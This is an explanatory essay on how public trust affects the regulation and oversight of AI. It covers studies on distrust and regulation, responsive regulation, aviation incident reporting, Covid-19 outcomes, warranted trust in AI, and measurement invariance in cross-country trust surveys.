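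The honest country in this model has not let its guard down, because its people are right to trust one another and rules would only cost them money. The pessimistic view also requires that people extend this trust to firms that have not earned it. That is plausible for AI, since a Dane's experience of honest Danish businesses is little evidence about a developer in California. But people don't always extend their trust this way, as Finns' reluctance to trust AI shows.

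### The evidence on distrust and regulation

Aghion and colleagues compared up to 57 countries on the share of people who say you can't be too careful with others and the number of steps needed to open a business legally. Differences in distrust account for about a third of the variation in steps. After adjusting for income, education and population, they found that ten percentage points more distrust went with about 15% more steps.

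The model is about voters, so the study also covers what people want. In surveys from the 1990s, about 92% of Russians and 78% of Spaniards wanted the government to control wages by law, compared with less than half of people in the Nordic and English-speaking countries. People in more distrustful countries wanted more control, and distrust accounts for a third of the differences between countries here too.

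Surveys of individuals show the same pattern, but the effects are mostly small. Among more than 73,000 people in the World Values Survey, those who distrusted others scored 0.16 points higher than their compatriots on a ten-point scale of support for government responsibility. This difference is statistically reliable but too small to decide many votes. People with no confidence in civil servants wanted no less government than others, which fits the idea that people can want rules from a state they doubt. The pattern is clearer in a 2006 survey of post-communist countries, where people who distrusted their government were about three percentage points more likely than others to prefer a planned economy. The difference was about eight points for people who distrusted foreign companies.

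This evidence does not establish what causes what. Heavy regulation may make countries distrustful, as the model allows, or some older feature such as a legal tradition may produce both. Aghion and colleagues describe their evidence as consistent with an effect of distrust on regulation, not as proof of one. To see whether regulation affects trust, they used the collapse of socialism, which they treat as a sudden cut in state control in countries with little trust. Between 1990 and 2000, acceptance of bribery rose by 7.7 points more in the formerly socialist countries than in wealthy democracies, and distrust of civil servants rose by about 12 points more. But distrust of other people, the model's main subject, rose by only 2.5 points more, which could be chance.

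The pattern also disappears among poor countries, partly because some post-communist countries combine high distrust with light regulation. Aghion and colleagues reply that these countries were still moving towards a stable outcome. Their reply may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute. The exception also matters for AI, because trust in AI is highest in poorer countries, where the theory has the least support.

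Calcagno and Jackson, in *Social Trust and Regulation*, object that comparisons between countries in a single period can't separate cause from effect, so they study changes in the United States from 1972 to 2017. They also give figures for the Nordic countries. In Norway, the share of people who trust others rose from 61% in the early 1980s to 75% in 2008–2009, while the country's score for freedom from regulation rose from 5.35 to 7.32 out of 10. These parallel trends are weak evidence that either caused the other, but they go in the direction the pessimistic view expects.

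### More rules are not the same as better protection

The number of steps needed to open a business measures how hard it is to start one, not how well the state prevents harm. In the model's dishonest outcome, the rules keep out every honest firm and admit the dishonest ones that pay. Such a country has more regulation than Norway but much worse protection. The same would be true of a country that required a licence for every AI system but whose officials sold the licences. Complicated rules can also fail without corruption. Hale, Borys and Adams, cited by Calcagno and Jackson, argue that regulation can become so hard to interpret that it reduces safety.

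Trusting countries also regulate some things heavily. Aghion and colleagues report Finland, Norway and Sweden as outliers, with much stricter rules on employment contracts than their levels of trust would predict. Voters there evidently accept strict rules when they want the protection, even though they trust one another.

Whether people who trust strangers want more government intervention seems to depend on their confidence in the state and in large companies. Pitlik and Kouba (2015), in *Does social distrust always lead to a stronger support for government intervention?*, found this pattern in surveys of at least 100,000 people in 37 mostly wealthy countries. Calcagno and Jackson summarise this research as finding that people who trust others are more likely to support regulation when they have high confidence in the regulators and low confidence in the companies. Many wealthy countries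 now combine widespread distrust of AI companies with fairly trusted public institutions, so trust between citizens could strengthen support for AI rules there. Pitlik and Rode (2019), in *Radical Distrust*, found in 68 democracies that people who trust others hold more moderate views on government intervention. A trusting public may therefore be less likely to reject AI rules outright or to demand extreme ones.

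The history of Barsebäck, a Swedish nuclear plant near Copenhagen, supports the pessimists on one point. Meyer concludes in *To trust or not to trust* that "productive mistrust" was important for nuclear safety, because it helped limit the risk, while trust helped people live with it. But Swedes and Danes are among the most trusting people in the world, and their trust in each other did not stop them from distrusting the institutions that promoted nuclear power on either side of the border.

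## The case that trust makes oversight work

No regulator can watch every firm, so most safety rules work only if firms and people follow them when nobody is looking. On the optimistic view, trusting societies have an advantage because people who trust the state and one another follow rules they could break, report mistakes they could hide, share data with regulators and accept inconvenient decisions. A distrustful country can get some of the same behaviour by hiring inspectors and lawyers and imposing fines, but this costs more and reaches fewer people. It may have more rules, as the regulation-and-distrust model predicts, and still get less safety from each one.

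### Following rules without force

Much of the theory comes from the political scientist Margaret Levi and the psychologist Tom Tyler. *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs* (Levi, Sacks and Tyler, 2009) describes how people come to feel that they ought to obey an authority, and how that feeling leads them to obey its laws. They are more likely to feel this way if the government is trustworthy and its procedures are fair. For example, a shopkeeper might pay her taxes because the local clinic has medicine and the tax office treats her the same as her neighbours.

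Levi and Sacks, in *Legitimating beliefs*, tested the idea with surveys from sub-Saharan Africa. People who saw their government as effective and fair were more willing to defer to the tax authorities, although a survey can't show whether they paid. Tyler (2015) similarly reports, from research on American policing, that belief in the law's legitimacy has at least as much influence as fear of punishment on whether people obey the law and help the police.

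Willing compliance also makes enforcement stronger against everyone else, provided the regulator knows which firms comply willingly. Suppose that following a safety rule costs a firm 10, the fine for breaking it is 100, and the regulator can inspect 40 of 1,000 firms a year. If all the firms care only about money, each faces an expected fine of 4 and breaks the rule. Now suppose 900 firms comply because they think they should, and the regulator knows which ones they are. It can spend all 40 inspections on the remaining 100, whose expected fine rises to 40, so they comply too. If the regulator can't tell the firms apart, it has to inspect at random, so the expected fine stays at 4 and the 100 go on breaking the rule.

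Levi (2019) later added that good services and fair procedures don't always explain why people accept a government's authority, because people must also share a view of what government is for. Someone may think the tax office is fair and still believe that testing chatbots isn't the state's role.

### Enforcement held in reserve

The best-known plan for regulating with a light touch comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), in which the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite arrange a regulator's options as a pyramid. According to *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement*, the regulator always starts at the wide base, by talking to the firm and appealing to its sense of responsibility, and resorts to coercion last. Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, calls such regulators "Benign Big Guns". They can rely more on persuasion when they have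 severe penalties available, as long as they also have a range of milder ones.

A regulator's willingness to forgive matters as much as its toughness. Suppose a firm saves 3 by cheating this year, and a regulator that finds out inspects it closely for a year, which costs the firm 5. Cheating then pays only if the chance of discovery is below 60%. If the inspections never ended, a firm caught once would have no reason to behave again.

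Trust makes the lower levels of the pyramid usable, because a firm will admit a problem early only if it expects a reasonable response. But the pyramid also needs serious penalties at the top, so trust is not enough if a country's AI regulator lacks them. Starting softly also lets a dishonest firm go unpunished the first time, which is tolerable for a leaking drain but less so for an AI system whose first serious failure could be very harmful.

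Regulators in many countries and fields have adopted responsive regulation, but there is less evidence that it works than its popularity suggests. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020) began with more than 1,000 journal articles that cite the book and kept 30 for a review of whether the approach works. On his website's *Responsive regulation* page, Braithwaite cites a 2016 review of corporate crime deterrence among the studies in its favour, though he is hardly neutral.

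### Reporting mistakes

Aviation authorities collect reports of small failures because such failures often precede accidents. Pilots and air traffic controllers see most of them first, and many involve their own errors.

In 1997, Denmark's freedom of information law forced its aviation authority to release the contents of its reports, according to a talk by the authority's director for quality (Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*). Airlines protested, accident investigators stopped passing on extra information, and by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level. In 2001 the Danish parliament unanimously changed the law to make reporting compulsory, make releasing a report illegal, and bar prosecutors from using a report against the person who filed it.

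Reports from flight crews rose by more than 75% in the first two years, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper that Denmark submitted to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. In 2002 the Danish authority received 3,617 reports in a country with about 1,700 registered aircraft. About a quarter concerned air traffic control, and some of these described a type of event that nobody had reported before.

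The reports also led to action. Many described a risk of runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it shouldn't be. Christensen's team traced most of the problem to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout, and ran a safety campaign in late 2002. Incursions by private aircraft rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, perhaps because more pilots were reporting them, and then fell to 9 by 2006. The numbers are small and there is no comparison group, but this is the pattern one would expect if reporting helped people fix the problem.

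Danes presumably trusted one another about as much in 1998 as in 1996, yet reporting halved. They had lost confidence that a report wouldn't be used against them, and a law restored it. The Danish case is good evidence that trust in a specific procedure matters, but weak evidence that a trusting national culture is enough.

Regulators and airlines also have to keep their promise not to punish people for what they report. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that some regulators call their voluntary reporting schemes non-punitive but still process any violation in the usual way, which often ends in punishment for the person who reported it. In an online survey of 539 European pilots, 84% trusted their airline to treat honest mistakes fairly, and 33% said they had failed to report safety information or had under-reported it. In an earlier Australian survey, the figures were 57% and 53%. European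 law protects such reporting, which may explain part of the difference.

The drawback of confidentiality is that the Danish public sees only an anonymised annual summary. An AI reporting scheme on the same model would give the regulator more information but journalists and outside researchers less. It would also need an exception for deliberate wrongdoing. The UK government's *Ethical business regulation* says that reporting needs a no-blame culture, but also that people who set out to break the law deserve proportionate penalties.

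### Bargaining over new technology

In the Nordic countries, employers and unions agree on many workplace rules themselves. None of the five has a general minimum wage set by law, and collective agreements set most minimum pay instead. Sweden's Co-determination Act of 1976 requires employers to negotiate with the union before they make an important change. An employer who wants software to schedule shifts or monitor staff would therefore usually have to discuss it with people who would see its failures firsthand. Trust makes this quicker, because each side can accept the other's account of the facts without hiring experts to check it.

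It is hard to say how much of this cooperation comes from trust, because unions that can strike also give employers a reason to keep their word, much as a regulator's penalties do. Across 33 countries, only 37% of people think their government is likely to work with companies and unions on long-term problems, according to the OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* (2026).

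### The Covid-19 comparisons

The pandemic gave researchers an unusually good chance to test these ideas, because every government asked its people to change their behaviour at about the same time. The largest study, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), estimated infections and deaths in 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021, using a model that corrected for under-reporting.

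The researchers first adjusted each country's infection rate for conditions that a government can't easily change, such as the season, altitude, population density and income. They then compared the adjusted rates with 28 indicators, one at a time, including measures of pandemic preparedness, health spending, democracy, corruption and trust. Because testing 28 indicators would produce some matches by chance, they set a stricter threshold, a p-value below 0.0018 instead of the customary 0.05.

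The preparedness scores were not meaningfully related to infections, but trust was. Trust in government accounted for about 7% of the variation in infections between countries, and trust in other people for about 17%. Bollyky and colleagues calculated that if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, and if the link were causal, the world would have had 12.9% fewer infections. The same calculation for trust in other people gave 40.3% fewer, with an uncertainty range of 24% to 51%.

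Trust was not related to the share of infected people who died, which depended mostly on age. That makes sense if trust works through the behaviour of millions of people and has little to do with treatment. By the same reasoning, trust in the rules could matter a lot for whether staff check a chatbot's output, because that depends on many people's habits. Public attitudes matter much less for whether a handful of engineers test a new model properly.

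The study is less clear about how trust reduced infections. In richer countries, both kinds of trust were associated with higher vaccination rates. But trust was already linked to fewer infections in the first ten months, before vaccines were widely available. Phone data showed that people reduced their movements more in less corrupt countries, but not significantly more in countries with higher trust. Trust may have worked through masks, distancing or staying at home when ill, which those data don't capture well, but Bollyky and colleagues could not confirm this.

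Lenton, Boulton and Scheffer (2022), in *Resilience of countries to COVID-19 correlated with trust*, measured how fast waves of cases and deaths fell from their peaks in more than 150 countries, up to December 2020. Waves fell faster where more people trusted others, with a rank correlation of 0.43 for cases and 0.40 for deaths. They also fell faster where governments tightened their rules during a wave. Countries that kept strict rules all the time tended to have less trusting populations and slower recoveries. This fits the optimistic view, since a trusting country can tighten rules when needed and relax them afterwards. Every country where more than 40% of people trusted others brought cases and deaths down almost completely, but so did several countries with little trust.

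### Evidence against a simple link

Other studies found that the two kinds of trust can pull in opposite directions.

Reiersen, Roll and colleagues (2022), in *Trust: A Double-Edged Sword*, compared confirmed Covid deaths in 107 countries. Trust in government that was 1% higher was associated with about 0.6% fewer deaths, and trust in scientists that was 1% higher with 3.6% fewer. But trust in neighbours that was 1% higher was associated with 2.1% more deaths. They suggest that people who trust their neighbours don't see them as a source of infection. Elgar, Stefaniak and Wohl, in *The trouble with trust* (2020), studied 84 countries early in the pandemic. As Elgar and colleagues summarised in a later reply to a commentary, deaths rose faster where people had less confidence in the state but also where they had more social trust.

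Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, found that across 35 mostly rich countries, ten percentage points more trust in government was associated with about 230 fewer deaths per million people, and ten points more trust in other people with about 150 fewer.

| Study | Countries | Outcome | Where trust in government is higher | Where trust in other people is higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bollyky and colleagues | 177 | Estimated infections | Fewer | Fewer |
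| Casey | 35 | Confirmed deaths | Fewer | Fewer |
| Reiersen and colleagues | 107 | Confirmed deaths | Fewer | More |
| Elgar and colleagues | 84 | Speed at which deaths rose | Slower | Faster |

The studies agree about trust in government but disagree about trust in other people. Timing can't explain the whole disagreement, because the first three all use data up to late September 2021. However, Reiersen and colleagues used a survey question about trust in neighbours, while the other two used one about trust in people in general. Countries also differ in how well they count deaths.

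Surveys within countries support the split between trust in other people and trust in government. Reiersen and colleagues cite a Norwegian study in which people who trusted others were less worried about the virus and less willing to follow the rules, while people who trusted the government followed more of the rules. A Swiss survey found a similar pattern. These results give some support to both sides of the debate about trusting societies.

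Sweden's response to Covid-19 shows that the value of compliance depends on how good the advice is. Its authorities at first relied mainly on recommendations, expecting a trusting public to follow them. Hallberg, Aakjaer and colleagues (2025) found in *Epidemiological outcomes and policy implementation in the Nordic countries* that Sweden had more infections, hospital admissions and deaths than its neighbours in the first three waves. For example, advice that cuts a person's risk by 20% lowers the average risk by 18% if 90% of people follow it, while a rule that cuts risk by 60% lowers the average by 30% even if only half of people follow it.

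The Swedish case isn't a simple failure, however, because Denmark did worse than Sweden in the fourth wave, and the five Nordic countries had similar excess mortality (deaths above the normal level) over the whole period to April 2022. Sweden's neighbours didn't abandon trust either, since none of them legally required people to stay at home. All five countries have trusting populations, so the differences between them come mostly from policy and timing.

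Trusting countries also tend to be more equal and less corrupt. Bollyky and colleagues tested each indicator separately, so their results may attribute some of the effects of equality and low corruption to trust. An analysis for the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, put trust in government, trust in other people, government integrity, inequality and income into one model. More trust in other people was still associated with fewer cases, but the five factors together explained only 32% of the variation in case rates.

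The date of the comparison can reverse the result. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared preparedness scores with death rates in the larger EU countries and Britain. Countries with higher scores had higher death rates early in the pandemic (a correlation of 0.52) but lower ones by July 2021 (−0.55). Averages also predict individual countries badly. Casey's model greatly overestimated deaths in Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, Japan and South Korea, which could close their borders more easily than most.

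The pandemic evidence therefore suggests only that trust in the authorities probably helps a country carry out a sensible policy. Trust in other people has uncertain effects and can make people less cautious.

### What optimists should expect for AI

If trust makes oversight work, trusting countries should receive more reports of AI incidents for the same amount of AI use. But who reports what is a better sign than the number of reports. *Reporting culture*, from the Finnish transport regulator Traficom, explains that people begin by reporting other people's misconduct, and report their own organisation's errors only once they expect fair treatment. A country where AI companies and hospitals regularly report their own near misses probably has a more developed reporting culture than one where all the reports come from angry customers.

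Covid testing offers some support for this. According to *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, countries where people trusted health workers had more complete data on infections and deaths, but trust in government made no difference. People seem to come forward when they trust whoever receives the information, so for AI, trust in the office that receives reports may matter more than trust in the government.

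If trust makes oversight work, trusting countries should also correct faulty systems sooner, because regulators hear about problems earlier and firms argue less about the remedy. Compulsory testing should be more widely accepted in these countries, even when it delays a popular product. Companies that trust the regulator to protect their secrets have less reason to fight a test, and people who trust it are more likely to believe the delay was necessary.

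The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) has the newest data on the trust this requires, from surveys carried out mostly in late 2025. A majority trusts the national government in only eight of 33 countries: Australia, Canada, Iceland, Luxembourg, Mexico, Norway, South Korea and Switzerland. Denmark, Finland and Sweden are not on the list, although their people are among the most trusting of one another. The OECD argues that trusted governments can carry out reforms without excessive enforcement, but its surveys measure opinions, not compliance.

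On average, 51% of people expect their government to be ready to protect lives in a large-scale emergency, while 42% expect it to regulate new technologies such as AI appropriately. Young adults also trust government less than older adults do, which complicates AI regulation because they are generally the most enthusiastic about AI.

An AI regulator may still be able to earn the trust it needs. The OECD found that everyday dealings with public services matter much more for people's trust in the civil service than for their trust in the national government. Trust in the government depends more on how people think it makes difficult decisions. People who are especially confident that those decisions rest on evidence are six percentage points more likely to trust the government than otherwise similar people.

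## The case that trust matters only when it is deserved

On a third view, what matters is whether people trust the institutions and systems that deserve it and don't trust the rest. This view holds that there is no general answer to what more trust does to a society, the question pessimists and optimists both ask, because trusting a careful regulator and trusting a negligent one have opposite effects. A country where 80% of people trust AI could then be safer than one where 30% do, or much less safe, depending on whether the AI deserves that trust.

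### Aiming at trustworthiness

The best-known defender of this view is the philosopher Onora O'Neill, a former president of the British Academy. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she rejects the common beliefs that trust has greatly declined, that there should be more of it and that society should rebuild it.

O'Neill argues in her part of *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) that the right aim is well-placed trust together with well-placed mistrust. One of her examples is Bernie Madoff, the American financier who defrauded hundreds of people of billions of dollars over almost two decades. His investors trusted him, and trusting him more would have increased their losses.

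To place trust well, people have to judge whether someone is honest, competent and reliable in a particular matter. A patient might reasonably trust a hospital to set a broken arm but not to keep its records secure. With AI, competence is a question about the model, and testers can measure it, but honesty is mostly a question about the company that makes claims for the model.

O'Neill thinks transparency isn't enough, because it only means making information public. A 200-page safety report does little for a reader who can't follow or check it. She wants organisations to communicate in a way their audience can assess, and to build a culture in which staff challenge one another when standards slip. She also warns that too much regulation can encourage firms to do only what the law requires.

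An organisation can lose trust by being honest. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. Firms therefore have a reason to hide their use of AI, and a firm that wants to be trustworthy has to disclose it and accept the loss of trust. Firms can also gain trust they haven't earned. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, warn that developers could misuse labels for "trustworthy" AI, much as companies exaggerate how green their products are. A label is better evidence of trustworthiness if the developer can't award it to itself.

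One objection to O'Neill is that trust may be valuable before anyone has earned it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that trust can be justified by its good effects or by its value in itself. A parent who lends a teenager the car may make her a more careful driver, and a regulator that begins with persuasion hopes for a similar effect on firms. This is a fair point about people and perhaps about companies, but it doesn't apply to an AI model, which won't make fewer errors because its users trust it.

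### Whether trust follows performance

Pippa Norris, a political scientist at Harvard, tested whether people trust governments that deserve it. Her book *In Praise of Skepticism* (2022) distinguishes sceptical people, who judge an institution roughly as its record warrants, from credulous people, who think it better than it is, and cynical people, who think it worse. A sceptic in this sense can be very trusting of an institution with a good record.

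*Trust in Government Redux* (Norris, 2022), the working paper behind the book, compares public trust with experts' ratings of government in 78 countries. Norris measured trust on a 100-point scale that combines confidence in the government, parliament, political parties and civil service, using surveys from 2017 to 2021. The expert ratings come from the World Bank and cover matters such as corruption, effectiveness and the rule of law. Norris split the countries into open and closed societies by how freely people can speak and find alternative sources of information.

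In the 43 open societies, people trusted better governments more. The correlation was 0.56, so the quality of government accounts for about 31% of the variation in trust. In the 35 closed societies the correlation was −0.15, too weak to distinguish from no link. Trust there was higher in the more autocratic countries, with a correlation of −0.64 between trust and a measure of liberal democracy. China, Vietnam and Tajikistan had some of the highest trust scores despite poor government ratings, while Norway, Sweden and Denmark had both high trust and good ratings.

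Norris thinks this is partly because people in closed societies may be afraid to answer honestly. She also considers whether they care more about order and growth than about the qualities the experts rate. But in the ten closed societies where she could check, people trusted institutions more when they believed them competent, impartial and free of corruption, much as people do elsewhere. This suggests that they apply similar standards but receive one-sided information.

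Her results on education are harder to interpret. In open societies with well-educated populations, the correlation between trust and the quality of government rises to 0.78. In the nine less-educated open societies it is −0.95, which would mean that trust is higher where government is worse. Norris argues that less-educated publics lack the skills to judge government, but that would predict a weak correlation, not a nearly perfect negative one. Nine countries are too few to settle the question.

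*In Praise of Skepticism* (2023), a review of the book with the same title, objects that it is unfair to call people credulous when the state controls everything they can read. It also points out that a simple split between open and closed societies puts Croatia in the same group as China. The expert ratings are a further problem because they are opinions too. In an open society, experts and citizens follow much of the same news, so they could agree and both be wrong.

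If Norris is right about the role of information, an open society does not guarantee well-placed trust in AI, because developers control much of what outsiders know about their models. Swedes can read about their government's failures in the newspaper, but they may know little more about a chatbot's failures than its developer chooses to publish.

### Warranted trust in AI

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) argues that people always trust an AI system to do something in particular, which it calls a contract. A bank might trust a credit-scoring model to predict who will repay, while an applicant trusts it not to discriminate by race. The model is trustworthy for a given contract if it can keep that contract, and trust in it is deserved, or "warranted", only if that ability causes the trust.

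Trust in a good model can therefore be unwarranted. Suppose an accurate model has an attractive interface. A user who trusts the model because of the interface will come to no harm, since the model works. But she would trust it just as much if an update made it inaccurate.

Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring people's trust in a model, changing the model's actual quality, and measuring their trust again. Suppose people accept 85% of the answers from a tool that is right 90% of the time, and a researcher then degrades the tool until it is right 60% of the time. If people now accept 60% of its answers, their trust was responding to the tool's quality. If they still accept 83%, their trust mostly came from something else.

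A large change isn't always a good sign, though. People who now accept only 5% of the answers have noticed the problem, but they are rejecting a tool that is usually right. Conversely, *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted, as with the user who liked the interface.

Most people can't test an AI system's reliability themselves, so they rely on experts, a track record or published results. These give good grounds for trust only if the test cases resemble the cases the user will meet. A model's high score on medical questions in English is weak evidence that it will answer them well in Yoruba.

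### Four combinations of trust and trustworthiness

According to Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, public confidence in a technology has rarely matched its safety. Trust and trustworthiness can each be high or low, which gives four combinations, and oversight can fail in any of them.

| Trust | Trustworthiness | Example | Likely oversight failure |
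|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Radiologists rely on a scan-reading tool that their hospital has tested on its own patients | Staff stop checking, so nobody notices when a new scanner makes the tool less accurate |
| High | Low | Managers use a well-designed but untested program to choose whom to interview | Managers accept its errors and dismiss complaints from rejected applicants |
| Low | High | Nurses ignore an accurate infection alarm because an older one kept going off for no reason | Patients get treatment late, and the hospital spends its time investigating a tool that works |
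| Low | Low | Tenants know that their city's housing chatbot is often wrong | Tenants use it anyway because there is no other way to get an answer, and stop reporting errors |

Low trust in a bad system protects only people who can act on that distrust, and some people follow advice they say they distrust. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones but changed their judgements by a similar amount after advice from either.

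Governments worry about low trust in a good system because public resistance can stop a useful service. In a review cited in the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector*, public resistance was a potential challenge in almost half of the government uses of AI. On O'Neill's view, officials should first ask whether the public is right to distrust the system.

A national survey measures how much people trust AI, but not whether the AI deserves it. Nigerians and Finns can use many of the same chatbots, yet Nigerians are far more willing to trust AI. Both publics could be right, or both wrong, because a chatbot may work better in one language than another, and people have different alternatives. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time may be a sensible choice for someone with no doctor nearby but not for someone who can see a doctor tomorrow.

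### Measuring trustworthiness independently

The claim that trust should match trustworthiness is nearly empty without a separate measure of trustworthiness, because any level of trust could be the right one.

Asking users how good a system is doesn't provide such a measure. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), an experiment on showing ordinary users a model's limitations, participants rated 15 of the model's predictions on how much they trusted each one, how trustworthy it was and how accurate it was likely to be. The three ratings correlated at between 0.87 and 0.93, so participants barely distinguished between them.

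Beltrão and colleagues tried to establish how much trust is enough by dividing scores on their five-point scale into three bands. Scores of 2.30 or below count as undertrust, 2.31 to 3.60 as adequate trust, and 3.61 or above as overtrust. Someone who gives a mildly favourable answer to six of the nine statements and a neutral answer to the other three scores 3.67, which counts as overtrust.

The bands are based on how respondents described their own trust, not on how well the technology worked. People who said they trusted the system completely scored 3.68 on average for police facial recognition and 3.67 for payment by face scan, so the cut-offs for the two technologies were almost the same. They would presumably have been just as close if one of the systems had failed half the time. The researchers say the bands need testing on other technologies.

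Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that scoring a narrow tool against known correct answers works only when the problem is well defined. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm approaching. An AI tool correctly tells her that the left path is shorter. She takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and injures her head. The better question may have been whether to wait or turn back.

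Many important decisions have no agreed right answer to score an AI's advice against. Benk and Sokol add that an AI system may change what its user wants, which changes the standard for judging its advice. Other researchers have tried to solve the problem with statistical decision theory, but that assumes people already know their options and how much they value each outcome.

This objection is serious for general-purpose chatbots, which people consult about careers, illness and politics. It weakens O'Neill's argument about institutions less, because even without a benchmark for advanced AI, an inspector can find out whether a developer ran the safety tests it promised and reported the results honestly. Such checks can expose an untrustworthy company before a disaster, though they can't show that an honest company is competent to prevent one.

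### What divides the three views

The disagreement between pessimists, optimists and those who care only about deserved trust comes down to four questions.

- **Are trust scores from different countries comparable?** Pessimists and optimists both need to know which countries trust more before they can test their predictions. O'Neill and Norris's view needs comparable scores too, along with a measure of what is being trusted.
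- **Does trust make people less vigilant?** Pessimists expect people who trust AI to see less risk and check less. Optimists can accept this if organisations and regulators do the checking instead. If trust is warranted, people should check less when a system is reliable and more when it gets worse.
- **Does trust lead to fewer rules?** Pessimists expect trusting publics to ask for less regulation. Optimists expect them to accept sensible rules and follow them. On the third view, it depends on whether people trust the companies or the regulator, and whether either deserves it.
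- **Does trust delay the correction of failures?** Pessimists expect trusting countries to notice failures late, while optimists expect earlier reports and quicker remedies. If Norris is right, speed should depend more on whether journalists, courts and the public can get evidence of a failure than on how trusting the country is.

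## Whether trust scores can be compared between countries

Comparing trust scores between countries assumes that people everywhere understand the questions and use the answer scale in the same way. In the Melbourne survey, Nigerians average 5.3 and Finns 3.2 on the seven-point scale of willingness to trust AI. Nigerians may be more willing to trust AI, but part of the gap could come from differences in how the two publics interpret the questions or use the scale.

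Measurement invariance means that a set of questions measures the same thing in the same way in every group compared. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023) stress in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* that this is not the same as equal scores. If a scale is invariant, even a large difference between two countries' scores is real. Two countries can also score the same on a scale that isn't invariant, but the match may be an accident. Checks for invariance have become more common, but a 2014 review that Leitgöb and colleagues cite found that very few comparative studies made them.

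### What a survey answer consists of

Researchers can't observe an attitude directly, so they ask several questions and treat the answers as signs of it. The standard model for one question in one country is:

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

The attitude is the person's actual trust, measured from a reference level set at 0. The intercept is the average answer of people at that reference level. The loading is how many points the answer rises when the attitude rises by one unit. The error covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a misread question or a bad mood.

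For example, if a question has an intercept of 4 and a loading of 0.8, people one unit above the reference level answer 4.8 on average, and people two units below it answer 2.4. Random errors cancel out across a country, so the country's average answer is the intercept plus the loading times the average attitude. Two countries can therefore have different average answers because their intercepts or loadings differ, even if their people trust AI equally.

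Statisticians distinguish several levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before. Configural invariance means that the same questions group together as measures of the same attitude in every country. It fails if, for example, people in one country distinguish a system's competence from its honesty and people in another don't. Configural invariance alone doesn't permit any numerical comparison.

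Metric invariance adds the condition that each question has the same loading in every country. Researchers can then compare how the attitude relates to factors such as age. Suppose the young are one unit more trusting than the old in both countries, but a question's loading is 0.8 in the first country and 0.4 in the second. The age gap in the answers would be 0.8 points in the first country and 0.4 in the second, and a researcher who assumed equal loadings would wrongly conclude that the age gap in trust is half as large in the second country.

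Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts, and researchers can compare countries' averages only when it holds. Strict invariance also requires equal error variances, but comparing averages doesn't depend on it, and most researchers don't test for it.

When a trust survey has metric but not scalar invariance across two countries, their scores are much like temperatures in Celsius and Kelvin, which have degrees of the same size but different zeros. A rise of five degrees means the same on both scales, but the raw numbers can't be compared directly, since a room at 293 kelvin is no hotter than one at 20 degrees Celsius.

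### A false gap between two equal countries

Suppose that people in countries A and B are equally willing to trust AI, with an average attitude of 0 in both. Researchers ask them four questions on a seven-point scale: whether they would rely on AI's answers, share personal information with it, follow its advice about money, and call it good for the country. Each question has a factor loading of 0.8 in both countries.

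In country A all four intercepts are 4, so the average score is 4. In country B the first three intercepts are also 4, but the last is 4.6, perhaps because the government has promoted AI as a national project and people feel they should approve of it. Country B's average score is (4 + 4 + 4 + 4.6) / 4 = 4.15, so it appears to trust AI more by 0.15 points, although its people are no more willing to rely on it.

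A gap of 0.15 is small on a seven-point scale, but it can be statistically significant in a large survey. With 1,000 respondents in each country and a standard deviation of 1.3, the gap is about 2.6 standard errors, which researchers would ordinarily interpret as a difference in trust.

Researchers can detect this error by comparing the gap between countries on each question. If people in country B really trusted AI more, all four answers would be higher by the same amount, because the loadings are equal. Instead, the gaps are 0, 0, 0 and 0.6. No single difference in attitude produces that pattern, so a model with equal intercepts fits the data poorly.

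Now suppose that people in country B answer all four questions 0.6 points higher for a reason unrelated to AI, so their average score is 4.6 instead of 4. A real difference of 0.75 units in attitude would produce the same answers, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and the researchers can't distinguish the two explanations from these four answers alone. The model with equal intercepts fits perfectly, the scale counts as scalar invariant, and the researchers wrongly report that country B trusts AI more.

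Passing the test shows only that the questions are consistent with one another; countries may still use the scale differently. This problem is serious for trust surveys because acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content, can raise scores on every favourable statement about AI at once.

### Testing for invariance and repairing failures

Most researchers test for invariance with multigroup confirmatory factor analysis. They fit the model to all the countries at once, first letting each country have its own loadings and intercepts, then requiring equal loadings, and finally requiring equal intercepts too. Each added constraint normally makes the fit worse, so they check by how much.

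A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a model that fits no better than one assuming the answers are unrelated. By convention, a level of invariance fails if imposing it lowers the CFI by more than about 0.01. Many researchers also check RMSEA, which is 0 for a perfect fit, and treat a rise of more than 0.015 as a warning. An older test, based on the chi-square statistic, tends to reject invariance over trivial differences when samples are large. The CFI and RMSEA limits are rules of thumb based on simulations, so a CFI drop of 0.009 is hardly better than one of 0.011.

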